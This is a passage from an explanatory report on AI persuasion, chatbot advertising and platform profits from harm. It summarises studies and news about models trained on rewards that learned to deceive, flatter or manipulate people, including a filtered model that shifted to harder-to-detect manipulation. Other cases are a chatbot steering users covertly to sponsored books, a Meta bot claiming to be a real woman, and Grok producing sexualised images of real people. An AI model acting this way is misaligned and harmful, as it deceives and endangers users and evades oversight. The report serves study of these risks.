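AdLlama could not have learned to target people in this way, because its training included nothing about who would see each ad. A system that writes a different ad for each viewer could learn to do so, and a platform has far more information about its viewers than Williams and colleagues' model had about its users. Their result also held for other models with up to 27 billion parameters. But the users were simulated, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble.

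### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI accidentally ran a similar experiment on real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Among other changes, its training added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour.

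Before the release, a small group of users tried the update and liked it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off. None of the formal pre-release checks measured flattery. OpenAI followed the users' feedback and released the update, then withdrew it four days after the rollout began. It has since promised to block releases over problems such as deception even when user tests look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

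The episode shows that approval ratings can mislead a company with real customers, although OpenAI made several changes at once and nobody can say how much the ratings contributed. The quick reversal counts against the view that companies will keep any product people like, however harmful. But this flattery was obvious, and OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice it if it had affected only one user in 50, as in the simulation.

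### What honesty costs

Telling a model to be honest achieves little if training rewards something else. El and Zou's instructions already asked for accuracy. Wei and colleagues also gave their prosecutors definitions of 11 forbidden tactics, including false information, threats and telling the juror what to believe. The prosecutors used these tactics slightly less at first, but reinforcement learning soon brought them back, sometimes in answers where the model had noted the ban in its reasoning. The effect of training on honest arguments beforehand also wore off, though not completely when the arguments came from a stronger model. Another group of prosecutors learned to recognise invented claims almost perfectly but still used forbidden tactics about as often as before.

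Changing the reward worked better. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the new version was:

reward = increase in the juror's belief − 0.3 × number of forbidden tactics used

Suppose a prosecutor uses two forbidden tactics to move the juror from 0.1 to 0.9. The reward is the 0.8 shift minus a 0.6 penalty for the tactics, which leaves 0.2. An honest argument that moves the juror only from 0.1 to 0.5 earns 0.4, so training now favours the honest argument.

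With this penalty, the number of forbidden tactics per case fell by more than half, and by 60% to 72% in models that had first been trained on honest arguments written by GPT-5.4-mini. The penalty reduced coercion more than falsehood, perhaps partly because it counted each type of tactic only once, so a prosecutor who had invented one witness could invent more without increasing the penalty.

On a rough comparison, the penalty also removed more than half of the persuasiveness that the models gained from training. Training with the penalty increased the shift in the juror's belief by 26% to 27%, or by 31% and 49% in the two models first trained on honest arguments. Training without the penalty increased the shift by about 75% and 130%, though from a different starting prompt.

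That is far more than the 2% in the toy model, where the link between engagement and harm was weak. The loss from honesty seems to depend on how much dishonesty helps. It helped a great deal with a juror who had to believe the evidence, and apparently much less in El and Zou's markets. No comparable figure exists for real advertising. Ads might be fairly easy to check, because a product catalogue lists the facts, much as the court records did.

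Harmful advice is harder to check for than false statements. Williams and colleagues mixed general safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. The model's scores on safety tests improved, but its harmful behaviour hardly changed. They also used another model to remove training conversations it rated as harmful. This helped in some tasks, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the ticket and learned to talk people out of the trip instead, which is harder to detect. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), penalising agreement will reduce flattery, but nobody yet knows how much of the usefulness gained from training on people's preferences would also be lost.

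Reinforcement learning can also improve behaviour when it rewards good behaviour. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) reports that targeted training produced better-behaved trading agents, which outperformed frontier models in its simulated markets. A company that sells access to training can refuse certain uses. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

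## Do generated and personalised messages persuade more?

Most of those experiments used simulated audiences, and real people may be harder to persuade. Current models often persuade better than people do, at least in long conversations. Tailoring the text to the reader seems to add little. The least certain question is how much of an effect measured in a paid experiment would remain in a feed, where people can scroll past, and this question matters most for the amplification argument.

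### AI persuaders against human ones

Until 2025, LLMs and humans seemed about equally persuasive. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared the two directly. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the results varied between studies more than chance would explain, and seven studies were too few to attribute the variation to any one cause. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and several of those included had used GPT-3, so the average describes models that are now very old. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, similarly wrote that AI content can be as effective as human content in experiments.

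Newer models are more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people. In one comparison, some participants watched a short video of a person arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, while others chatted with an LLM that argued for the same policy. Compared with a placebo, the video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. Some of the gap may come from longer exposure rather than better arguments, because the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical chat ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot.

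Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested human persuaders in the same format. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

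| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points, compared with a chat about something else |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

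When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it lost this advantage and did no better than the coached debaters. Without those limits, the AI answered almost instantly with 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits also reduced the AI's checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more material, an advantage it would largely lose in an advertisement or a short post.

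The evidence that AI can also make better advertisements is weaker. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) asked 800 people to choose between a human-made and an AI-made ad for a phone, and 59.1% preferred the AI's. The AI's lead was largest when the ads appealed to expert authority (63%), and there was no clear lead when they urged people to hurry before supplies ran out (51.5%). The sample of viewers was reasonably large, but the study used only four pairs of ads, one for each type of appeal, so one weak human design could shift the result. The study also measured which ad people preferred, not whether they bought the phone.

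### More claims, more of them false

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how conversations with 19 LLMs changed the opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. They told the models to use one of eight strategies, such as storytelling or appealing to the listener's moral values. The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. If people are persuaded by the number of claims, a model trained to persuade may produce claims faster than it can get them right.

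The researchers then checked 466,769 of the models' claims using an LLM whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. When instructed to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell by a similar amount.

Optimising replies for persuasion also reduced accuracy, though by less. The researchers trained a reward model on past conversations to predict how far each reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, an LLM drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model selected one. This procedure is much like the one in the toy model, but with a real audience. For two open Llama models, it raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points, from a base of 7.3, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Training the models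 to imitate successful conversations instead raised accuracy by 4.9 points and did not measurably change persuasiveness.

False claims themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. A large Llama model told to fabricate information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. El and Zou's market simulations also suggested this. If this holds for advertising and politics generally, a company could insist on accuracy and lose little.

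In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their conversation partner had lied or made things up. The answers had almost no relation to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). El and Zou had suggested that real people might punish invented claims more than simulated people do, but participants in these conversations apparently could not. Audiences therefore give no incentive for accuracy, and someone else has to check the claims.

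However, Chen and colleagues found no overall benefit when they gave their models the same instruction to pile on facts. It made GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive, reducing its effect from 17.1 points to 12.7, while Claude, Gemini and Grok became slightly more persuasive.

### What personal data adds

A message could also persuade by being tailored to its reader. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found early support for this idea in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. They had GPT-3 write pairs of iPhone ads for opposite personalities, such as one for enthusiastic extraverts and one for quiet people, and asked participants which ad in each pair was more effective. In the larger of two studies, with 471 people, each standard deviation of extraversion was associated with a 0.29 standard deviation stronger preference for the extravert's ad. The figures were 0.20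 for conscientiousness and 0.16 for openness, and there was no effect for agreeableness. Telling people that an AI had written the ads, or even that it had tailored them to personalities, made no detectable difference.

Meguellati and colleagues got a more mixed result in an earlier study with 400 people and one-line phone ads by GPT-3.5. People who scored high on openness gave the ad written for them 4.14 out of 5, and other people gave it 3.71. Ads aimed at anxious people did not work better on anxious people, whether the LLM or a human wrote them. When participants saw all the ads side by side, they chose the LLM's and the human-written ones about equally often (51.1% and 48.9%).

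The best-known evidence for personalisation comes from a debate experiment. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) matched 900 people with either a human opponent or GPT-4 for a ten-minute written debate. Half of the opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Compared with a human opponent who lacked these details, GPT-4 raised the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent by 81% when it had the details and by 22% when it did not. The 22% increase could easily be due to chance.

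The experiment is compatible with a large benefit from personal data and with none, although the researchers originally concluded that the personal details made the difference. The relevant comparison is between GPT-4 with the details and GPT-4 without them. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error in that comparison. The odds were 49% higher with personal details, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% lower to 128% higher (p = 0.07).

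Far larger samples suggest that personalisation makes messages slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tried giving models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, training models on personal data, and using a personalised reward model. On average, these methods added 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points. No single method added more than a point.

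These results conflict less than they seem to. Matz and colleagues compared ads suited to opposite kinds of people, so a matched ad was tested against a mismatched one. An advertiser wants to know whether a tailored ad beats its best general ad, which is a harder test. Liking an ad is also a weaker outcome than changing one's mind. In conversation, even a model with no profile of the person can adapt to what they write, so a profile adds less. Sample size matters too, since an experiment with 900 people can miss a half-point difference that one with 77,000 can detect.

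None of these studies used as much personal information as a platform holds. Six demographic facts are a poor substitute for years of clicks, purchases and chatbot conversations. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, made a similar point about their own experiment, in which demographic tailoring had no effect, and expected later models or methods to do better. The studies also did not test another way platforms can use personal data, which is to choose who sees an ad without changing its wording.

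Even a small benefit from tailoring could be profitable. The 0.43-point difference is a relative gain of about 5%. If tailoring raised an ad's response rate by the same proportion, from 0.5% to 0.525%, it would bring one extra purchase per 4,000 showings.

### From paid attention to a feed

Researchers pay participants to read the messages, but people can scroll past them in a feed. In the 2025 experiments, reading a single 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more. If only one in 50 people read that message in a feed, and it had the same effect on them and none on anyone else, the average shift would be 0.14 points.

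The effect shrinks further over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Some of the AI's effect lasted, which is evidence that participants had not only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

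Whether persuasion lasts matters less when the persuader needs only one action. In another of their experiments, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers with professional fundraising experience increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later, but the charity already had the money. A seller or fraudster also needs only one payment, so the rapid fading of effects on political opinions is little reassurance about advertising and fraud.

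The best evidence on ads in a real feed comes from the AdLlama trial, which found two extra clicks per thousand showings but compared one AI with another. The closest thing to a field test on opinions is an experiment on people who had not agreed to take part.

From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them and award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. For some comments, they first used a model to infer the original poster's age, gender, location and politics from earlier posts. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI's comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments did. Tailored comments did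 barely better than generic ones, which fits the larger experiments.

The forum's moderators, who learned of the study only afterwards, complained that it had manipulated people without their consent and broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. The researchers replied that the risk was serious enough to justify a test under realistic conditions, and that a person had reviewed each comment before it was posted. Reddit threatened legal action, the university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. The result is suggestive at best, because people visit that forum to have their views challenged and the human comments came from anyone who felt like replying. Some of the AI's success may also have come from invented life stories, which an honest commenter could not use.

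Covert political campaigns have had less success. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network from China that used ChatGPT in a campaign against new data centres in the United States. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation*, the campaign "achieved basically nothing". *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI banned accounts that promoted a pro-Russian think tank with research misattributed to real academics. In October, OpenAI reported on further campaigns whose AI-written comments drew little attention.

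These cases support the sceptics' view that reaching people is harder than writing the messages. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* notes that for accounts tied to Rybar, a Russian network, impact depended more on the accounts' reach and coordination. But OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, so its reports would miss a campaign that runs an open model on its own computers.

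The same article describes a fake dating agency, run from Cambodia, that used chatbots to keep up conversations with young men in Indonesia and take their money. Victims of romance scams want to keep talking, unlike the targets of political campaigns, so these scams come closer than any post in a feed to the long exchanges in which AI persuades best.

### A billion views

A tiny effect can still decide a close election if enough people see the message. Suppose a party's posts get a billion views, 100 for each of 10 million voters, and together persuade one voter in 1,000 to switch to it from its main rival. Then 10,000 people switch, and the margin between the two parties moves by 20,000 votes. Few experiments could detect an effect this small, which is 0.1 percentage points. Even the estimate for personalisation, which drew on tens of thousands of people, is uncertain by about 0.2 points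 in either direction.

Suppose the other party reaches the same voters just as often with equally good posts. It wins back 10,000 people, and the margin doesn't change. If it gets only half as many views, and the effect is proportional to views, it wins back only 5,000 of the 10,000 people it lost. In a two-sided contest, the danger therefore comes much more from unequal access to the technology or the audience than from persuasive AI that both sides can use.

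For their effects to cancel out, the messages must also push people in opposite directions. Two betting companies with equally good ads may take no customers from each other, but both sets of ads encourage people to bet, so total betting could rise. Two parties that post insults about each other might leave the vote unchanged but make their supporters angrier. An experiment that measured only each company's share of customers or each party's share of the vote would find no effect in either case.

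### Advertisements inside chatbot answers

Chatbots avoid some of the obstacles to persuasion in a feed, because the person has started the conversation, is reading the answers and may be about to buy something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five leading LLMs.

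| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

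Random choice would give a rate of 20%. The accuracy figure is the average share of the books a person named as sponsored that really were, counting zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Conversation alone made little difference, since a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first did about as well as the search page. Active persuasion more than doubled the rate, and only 22% of the people exposed to it reported any steering.

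A warning at the start and labels throughout informed some participants about the sponsorship, but the share who chose a sponsored book fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%. This drop was not statistically significant, although the true reduction could be as large as about 12 points.

How much this hurt anyone is less clear. Participants could trade their book for $1, and those whom a chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups, but most of those who had wanted their book still did. However, the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so these were on average as good as the others. A real sponsor might pay most to promote a product that people would not otherwise choose.

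Evidence is mixed on whether labelling a message as AI-written changes how persuasive it is. Matz and colleagues found that disclosure had no effect. In the phone-ad study, people who correctly identified the AI's ad preferred it 50.3% of the time, compared with 71.5% among those who guessed wrong. The 50.3% is effectively a tie, since the other 49.7% of that group chose the human ad, though Meguellati and colleagues read it as a win for AI because it exceeds the 40.9% that human ads got overall. Participants guessed after choosing, so some may have assumed that the ad they liked was the human one.

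As of May 2026, the major chatbots did not advertise by covert persuasion, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026). OpenAI puts labelled ads below ChatGPT's answers for some users and says they do not influence the answers. Microsoft also places ads below Copilot's replies, while Google can show them within its AI search summaries. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads. Meta has disclosed no paid placement in its chatbot's answers. The book experiment therefore shows what a company could do if it stopped separating ads from answers, and how few customers might notice.

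Whether such influence counts as manipulation is debatable. The chatbot that hid its purpose clearly manipulated people, because it influenced them without their awareness. The labelled chatbot is harder to classify, because it told people what it was doing and they mostly stood by their choices. A political chatbot that offers 25 factual claims can appear to persuade honestly while misleading people, because over a third of the claims may be wrong and listeners cannot tell which. Bengio and colleagues list "influence and manipulation" among the malicious uses of AI and treat threats to human autonomy separately, as a systemic risk. A chatbot trained to sell doesn't fit neatly under either heading, since it could mislead buyers without anyone intending it to.

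Klenk (2025) suggests in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that disclosure may not be enough, because people tend to respond to fluent, attentive text as if a person with intentions had produced it, even when they know otherwise. A shopper may know that a recommendation is sponsored and still take it as advice from someone who has listened.

Qiu and Mei propose measuring commercial influence as the change an intervention makes to the probability that a product is recommended or chosen. Against the 20% baseline in the book experiment, the openly persuasive chatbot's influence was about 41 percentage points. Only someone who can run the system with and without the intervention can calculate this. The calculation also becomes harder as the influence moves from naming a product to framing the question, steering what the person does next or shaping tastes over months. Labels can't mark an omission,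 such as when a chatbot leaves a cheaper rival product out of its answer.

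## Do platforms earn money from harm?

A platform can make money from harmful content because someone pays to show it, or because it keeps people on the site long enough to see more ads. The platform may also tolerate content that earns it little if a filter strict enough to catch it would block profitable content too. But it can lose money if harmful content makes users or advertisers leave. Researchers can measure part of these gains and losses by removing harmful posts and recording what people do.

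### Removing hostile posts

In February 2023, a TikTok-like platform in India with about 200 million users replaced the personalised feeds of some 2 million randomly chosen people with random posts. About 6 million others kept their usual feed. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) compared 231,814 active Hindi-language users from the two groups, using Google software to identify toxic (rude or abusive) posts. Most of the toxic posts about politics attacked India's Muslim minority.

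| Average user, one month | Personalised feed | Random posts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts viewed | 19 | about 14 | −27% |
| All posts viewed | 247 | 212 | −14% |
| Time in the app | about 7 hours | about 4.5 hours | −35% |

Kalra estimates that making the same change for all users would have cost the platform about 4 million rupees ($48,000) in advertising revenue in the first month. The loss is small because the platform charged only 0.55 rupees per thousand ads shown, but it reflects a drop of one-seventh in the number of posts people viewed.

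Toxic posts did not necessarily earn that money, because the random feed also removed the greetings, devotional videos and other harmless posts that people liked. Roughly half of the drop of five toxic posts came from people using the app less. If they had viewed 14% fewer posts with the same share of toxic ones, they would have seen 2.7 fewer toxic posts.

Users' behavior suggests that some people want toxic content. Those who had seen the most of it before cut their viewing by 23% and reported spending more time on other platforms. Those who had seen the least were shown about 13 toxic posts a month instead of 10 and did not cut back. People with random feeds were also 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one.

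*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that hid only toxic content, which makes the result easier to interpret. Its 742 participants, recruited mostly through Twitter ads aimed at the United States, installed a browser extension in 2022. For 391 of them, the extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. It hid 6.6% of the content the platforms would have shown them and reduced the average toxicity score by 73%.

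Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day (9.2%) and time on YouTube by 0.6 minutes (6.8%). On Twitter, the change in time was too small to distinguish from chance, although people opened the site less often. People saw 2.3 fewer ads a day on Facebook (27%) and 0.5 fewer on Twitter (6%). At Facebook's 2022 price of $6.72 per thousand showings, 2.3 ads a day are worth about 1.5 cents a day per user. For 100 million such users, that would be more than $500 million a year, though these were heavy desktop users and may not be typical. The Facebook ad count is also less certain than the time measurement, because the researchers used an LLM to identify ads from their text.

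A company that cleans up its feed when its rivals don't may also lose some of its audience to them. People whose extension hid toxic posts spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mostly social media such as Reddit, where it hid nothing. The Decoder describes a similar experiment on X in which people with less hostile feeds spent less time there and gave fewer likes.

People can engage with toxic posts without enjoying them. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. People also seemed to want more money to reread a hateful post than a neutral one, as if it had made them curious but given them no pleasure. Posts that only contained swearing had no such effect. Three of the researchers formalise the idea in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content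 on Social Media* (2024). In their model, a platform funded by advertising can profit from content that makes its users worse off if the content keeps them there longer. In the simplest version, a subscription platform has no such incentive, because users would pay less for a service that harms them.

It is less clear that hostile posts harm the people who read them. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports that filtering out toxic content worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations. Loneliness may be one reason. Platforms may also be able to show less toxic content without losing engagement. In an eight-week experiment with 2,000 Bluesky users, a feed that limited the influence of extreme accounts showed people less toxic content without spoiling their enjoyment (Northwestern University, 2026). However,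 enjoyment does not necessarily bring revenue, and current evidence suggests that hostile posts bring advertising-funded platforms a modest amount of extra business.

### What scam advertisements earn

Fraudsters pay the platform directly for ads. Internal Meta documents describe in unusual detail how much the company earned from them and how it weighed that income against the harm. Reuters first reported on the documents in November 2025, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the articles.

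In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue for the year, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta earned about $7 billion a year from a narrower group of ads with clear signs of fraud, and people saw an estimated 15 billion of them a day. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give it.

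Even an accurate figure for scam-ad revenue would overstate what Meta gains from scams, because another ad takes the slot when Meta removes a scam ad. Suppose a fraudster's ad has a total value of $0.20 per showing in the auction, the best honest ad $0.12 and the next honest ad $0.11. If the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up, the fraudster wins and pays $0.12. If Meta bans the fraudster, the best honest advertiser wins and pays $0.11, so the ban costs Meta $0.01 per showing. The loss would be larger where few honest advertisers want the slot.

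According to Reuters, Meta banned an advertiser only when its software put the probability of fraud at 95% or higher. Of 20 advertisers at that threshold, 19 would be fraudsters and one would be honest. If the only choices were to ban or do nothing, the rule would make sense only for a company that considered banning one honest advertiser as bad as letting 19 fraudsters continue.

Meta had a third choice, which it called "penalty bids". Advertisers whom it suspected but did not ban had to pay more to win an auction. The effect depends on the size of the penalty. In the example above, suppose that Meta subtracts it from the fraudster's total value:

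| Meta's response | Ad that appears | Meta earns per showing |
|---|---|---|
| None | Scam | $0.12 |
| Penalty of $0.05 | Scam | $0.17 |
| Penalty of $0.10 | Honest | $0.11 |
| Ban | Honest | $0.11 |

With the small penalty, the fraudster's total falls to $0.15, which still wins, but the fraudster now pays the honest ad's $0.12 plus the penalty. The user sees the same scam and Meta earns five cents more. With the large penalty, the scam loses the auction. Lawfare therefore argues that the policy is as likely to encourage Meta to accept risky ads as to discourage fraudsters from placing them. Stone replied that tests after the policy began showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. If so, the penalties were high enough to push out some scams, though Meta also earned more from those that stayed.

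According to the documents, people who click on one scam ad are likely to see more scam ads, because the personalisation system treats the click as a sign of interest. The people most easily deceived may therefore see the most scams.

### What Meta would give up to prevent them

Other documents show that in the first half of 2025, the Meta team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not supposed to take actions that cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. That limit also covered revenue lost when honest ads were blocked by mistake. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

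Meta's experience in China is better evidence, because the company tried enforcement there and then relaxed it. Chinese businesses advertising to people abroad brought Meta more than $18 billion in 2024. Meta calculated that 19% of this came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year, which showed that Meta could remove about half of the banned advertising when it tried. Then, after what one document called "follow-up from Zuck", Meta disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

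The company also considered checking the identity of every advertiser, as Google was doing. Staff estimated that this would cost about $2 billion to set up and could reduce Meta's revenue by up to 4.8%, or nearly $8 billion at 2024 levels. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam ads, while the scam ads with the highest legal risk alone earned it $3.5 billion every six months. When Taiwan made identity checks compulsory, Meta's system showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries instead, and Meta recovered much of the lost revenue.

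Meta planned to lower the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 6% by the end of 2026. Stone said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that 70% of revenue now came from advertisers whom Meta considered verified, compared with 55% in 2024 according to the documents. The European Commission made a preliminary finding against Meta on 3 December 2026 (Smalley, *European Commission*, 2026), which Meta "firmly" rejected (Bot Mutiny, *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram*, 2026).

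This is the clearest case of a platform earning money from harm and tolerating it because prevention would be expensive. The targets suggest that Meta would have preferred less fraud, but only if it could reduce it at a pace that didn't hurt its revenue.

### Meta's tools and a test scam

Generative tools can also help fraudsters. In November 2025, Horwitz placed test ads on Facebook and Instagram advertising a 10% weekly return, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Meta's software offered ten AI-generated variants. One included the question "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and the phrase "a steady weekly income with our proven system", although Horwitz had no such system. The software suggested approving all the variants so that it could test them and spend the money on the best performers. Horwitz declined and ran the original ads, which reached more than 20,000 people.

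AdLlama's developers did not measure whether its ads were accurate. In one test, Meta's tool turned a misleading question into a false promise, but a single test cannot show how often this happens or whether training on clicks caused it.

Better ad text could also weaken a penalty bid. Suppose AI raises the response rates of the scam and the honest ads by 30%. The scam's total value rises from $0.20 to $0.26, and the best honest ad's rises from $0.12 to $0.156. A $0.10 penalty, which was enough to make the scam lose before, now leaves it at $0.16, so it wins. A percentage penalty would remain just as effective if AI helped both kinds of ads equally. But a fraudster can use false promises that an honest advertiser would reject, and so may gain more from AI.

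### Chatbots and children

Reuters reported in August 2025 on another internal document, more than 200 pages of rules for Meta's chatbots. The rules allowed a bot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. The bots were available to users aged 13 and older.

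Reuters did not report any revenue from these conversations. The evidence of a commercial motive comes from current and former employees, who said the rules reflected an emphasis on engagement. Two of them said Zuckerberg had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this. Chats became more valuable to the company a few months later, when it began using them to personalise ads.

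Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that new rules for teenagers' use of chatbots followed. At the time, Meta kept the rules that let bots give false information and engage in romantic role play with adults.

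Those rules could also hurt adults. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey who had suffered a stroke, believed a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" was a real woman. The bot told him it was real and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train to the city and died three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death.

Deleting a few passages cost Meta far less than a crackdown on scams would have, which may explain why it acted quickly. But the company had approved those passages, and it changed them after a journalist asked questions. There was no sign that users had begun to leave. A platform also contributes more directly to harm when its own generative model produces the material. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, distinguished between a platform letting a user post troubling material and the platform producing it.

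### Grok's images of real people

On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter photographs with Grok, without having to download or learn a special program. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) reports that the photographs could be of real people and that a request as simple as "put her in a bikini" was enough.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over the next 11 days, and estimated that about 3 million of the total, or 65%, were sexualised, including some 23,000 of children. Its definition was broad enough to include people in underwear or swimwear, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The group did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or establish who had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report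 Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The New York Times (2026) estimated more conservatively that at least 41% of Grok's posts over a few days, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women.

Grok posted its images on X, so the same company supplied the tool, the images and the feed where they could spread. Elon Musk helped publicise the trend by reposting generated images of himself and others, including Bill Gates, in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. The estimates count images made, not views, so they do not show how much X's ranking system promoted the images.

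X restricted Grok's image feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added blocks against undressing people on 14 January, according to Newswav. Several countries had banned Grok, beginning with Indonesia and Malaysia. Limiting the feature to subscribers probably reduced the number of images that undressed people, but for those five days it also gave people who wanted to make them a reason to pay.

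In the model by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, subscriptions remove the incentive to harm, but only because the model assumes that the harm falls on the subscriber. It does not cover this case, where someone could pay for the tool and make a picture that harms someone else. It is unknown whether X made money from the episode, since the bans and bad publicity may have cost more than any subscriptions brought in.

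### Low-quality AI video

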